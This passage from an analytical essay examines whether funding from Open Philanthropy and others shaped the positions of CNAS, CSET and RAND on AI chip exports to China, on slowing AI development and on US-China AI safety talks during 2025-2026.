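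about a fifth of the earlier estimate. Banks later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat him. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, joined in by urging Senate Republicans to drop the act, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a group that tracks corporate influence in government, notes that Sacks also had investments in AI companies while in office.

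The label fits a few supporters of the controls who worry about extinction. Banks had also taken on a Horizon fellow, although nobody has shown that the fellow worked on the bill. The label doesn't fit the letter to Lutnick, which made no argument about AI catastrophe and was signed by Pottinger and several conservative writers. It also doesn't fit John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, who objected to the H20 sales ten days before the letter, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025).

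Nvidia's commercial motive doesn't make it wrong about the policy, and researchers at large think tanks also opposed the GAIN AI Act. CSIS published an argument against it, comparing it to the Diffusion Rule and objecting that it would restrict older chips designed to comply with earlier controls. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued similarly. Open Philanthropy had paid for two technology fellows at Brookings in 2022, so a grant from the foundation evidently does not commit an institution to one view on chips.

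The best argument for selling is that bans lead customers to do without American suppliers. A former congressman makes this argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), where he recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites with no American parts and advertising the fact. He sees the same thing happening with chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But for most of that period Washington was approving the export of hundreds of thousands of chips to China, and Beijing was rejecting many of them. American bans therefore can't be the whole reason for Huawei's growth, and China may want its own chips whatever Washington does.

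### Conviction, convenience and Congress

CNAS provides the best evidence of conviction. Its researchers asked for better export controls in March 2025, when the White House still agreed with them. Tobin signed the letter after Trump changed his mind, and CNAS analysts kept opposing the sales in articles in 2025 and 2026. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so these were individual choices and better evidence of its analysts' beliefs than an official statement would be.

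CSET is harder to judge. Nobody from CSET or RAND signed the letter, but CSET promises not to advocate for policies, so its staff would probably avoid such letters even if they agreed with them. In November 2026 the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the H200s before Nvidia stopped shipping them. The remark was factual, but it undermined the administration's theory, because Chinese developers can't become dependent on chips that their government won't let in. Feldgoise had earlier helped write an article on the limits of the 2022 controls. He has reported facts that are inconvenient to both sides, which is hard to explain as loyalty to either a funder or an administration.

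Opposing the White House also carried less risk than it might seem, because Congress still wanted controls. An analyst who mainly wanted friends in government could keep them by agreeing with Moolenaar, Banks and 42 members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. By November 2026 the Treasury and the National Security Council were on the same side. The test therefore shows that these analysts did not simply follow the president, but they may still have followed the prevailing opinion among national security professionals, most of whom never changed their minds.

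Researchers who opposed the sales still took some risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reported "widespread fear among think tank researchers" who published work against Nvidia's interests, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog gives only his summary, and he is not neutral, since he now helps lead a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety. If he is right, some researchers probably wrote less than they wanted to, and the public record understates the opposition to the sales.

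If Open Philanthropy's money made analysts hawkish, they should also soften if their funder does. These events don't test that, because Open Philanthropy says it has no institutional view on AI, and it has not announced a change of mind about chips.

### Slowing AI and talking to Beijing

People who fear losing control of AI have a reason to slow American AI as well as China's, but those concerned only with military rivalry do not. These two groups of supporters should therefore have split in the autumn of 2026. A year to the day after the letter to Lutnick, 1,300 employees of American AI companies had called on the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped them organise, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Adler helps to run Guidelight. The Review traces some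 of Encode's money to funds led by Jaan Tallinn, who also supports the RAND division that works on AI.

A shared donor does not make RAND a supporter of the campaign. Its leadership's clearest statement on record came in April 2023, when Jason Matheny told the Senate that he opposed a pause. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose oversight trust Matheny joined in 2023, asked for slower development in September 2026. It is unconfirmed whether Matheny has changed his mind. The signatories of the letter to Lutnick would find it awkward to endorse a slowdown because they argued that scarce chips should go to American developers.

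Dialogue with China fits the think tanks' earlier work much better. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). RAND's 2025 papers on cooperating with Beijing and on verifying AI agreements predate the channel, so its analysts can't have written them to support it. The three think tanks' reactions to the channel are less clear than their earlier recommendations.

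Some CNAS staff were fighting chip sales, but in 2026 CNAS also published a commentary urging Trump to talk to Xi about military AI. The two leaders met in Shenzhen that November, and Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two countries' 2024 agreement dealt only with the use of nuclear weapons. The new one covers much more but promises less, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without making it. Nothing suggests that the commentary prompted the new agreement.

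The timing of the Shenzhen meeting bears on the worry that chip controls make cooperation on safety impossible. The Commerce Department issued its November rule three days before the two presidents met, and China's government threatened countermeasures, yet the presidents still reached an understanding on military AI. Trump suggested that America might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The AI Overwatch Act would bar those sales for at least 18 months, so the president and the bill's sponsors may disagree less than their arguments suggest.

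### Funding under attack

By September 2026 the administration was portraying effective altruists as the enemy in pro-AI internet memes, as Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*. Of the three think tanks, RAND has the most to lose from a hostile government, because most of its money is federal. In July the Pentagon was ready to pay RAND's defence research institute nearly $1 billion for modelling war games, according to *Пентагон готов заплатить RAND* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. That would be about twenty times the $46 million in gifts that the foundation has published. A RAND manager who wanted to please the largest funder would therefore try to please the Pentagon.

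The July report came two months before the Defense Department posted its slogan against effective altruism, so it can't show whether RAND has lost any work because of the attacks. Neither RAND nor CSET appears to have lost funding since, but this is weak evidence because federal contracts often run for years and funders seldom announce that they have let a grant lapse. CSET is better protected from the White House in one respect, since most of its money has come from a foundation the administration does not control.

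Effective altruism seems to be recovering. The movement shrank after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known donors, was later convicted of fraud. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement was now "on an up", citing attendance at its New York conference in October 2026, as Khaleej Times reported. Robinson has an interest in saying so, but a growing movement would give the foundation more people to recruit and more donors to work with, even if association with the movement has become a liability in Washington.
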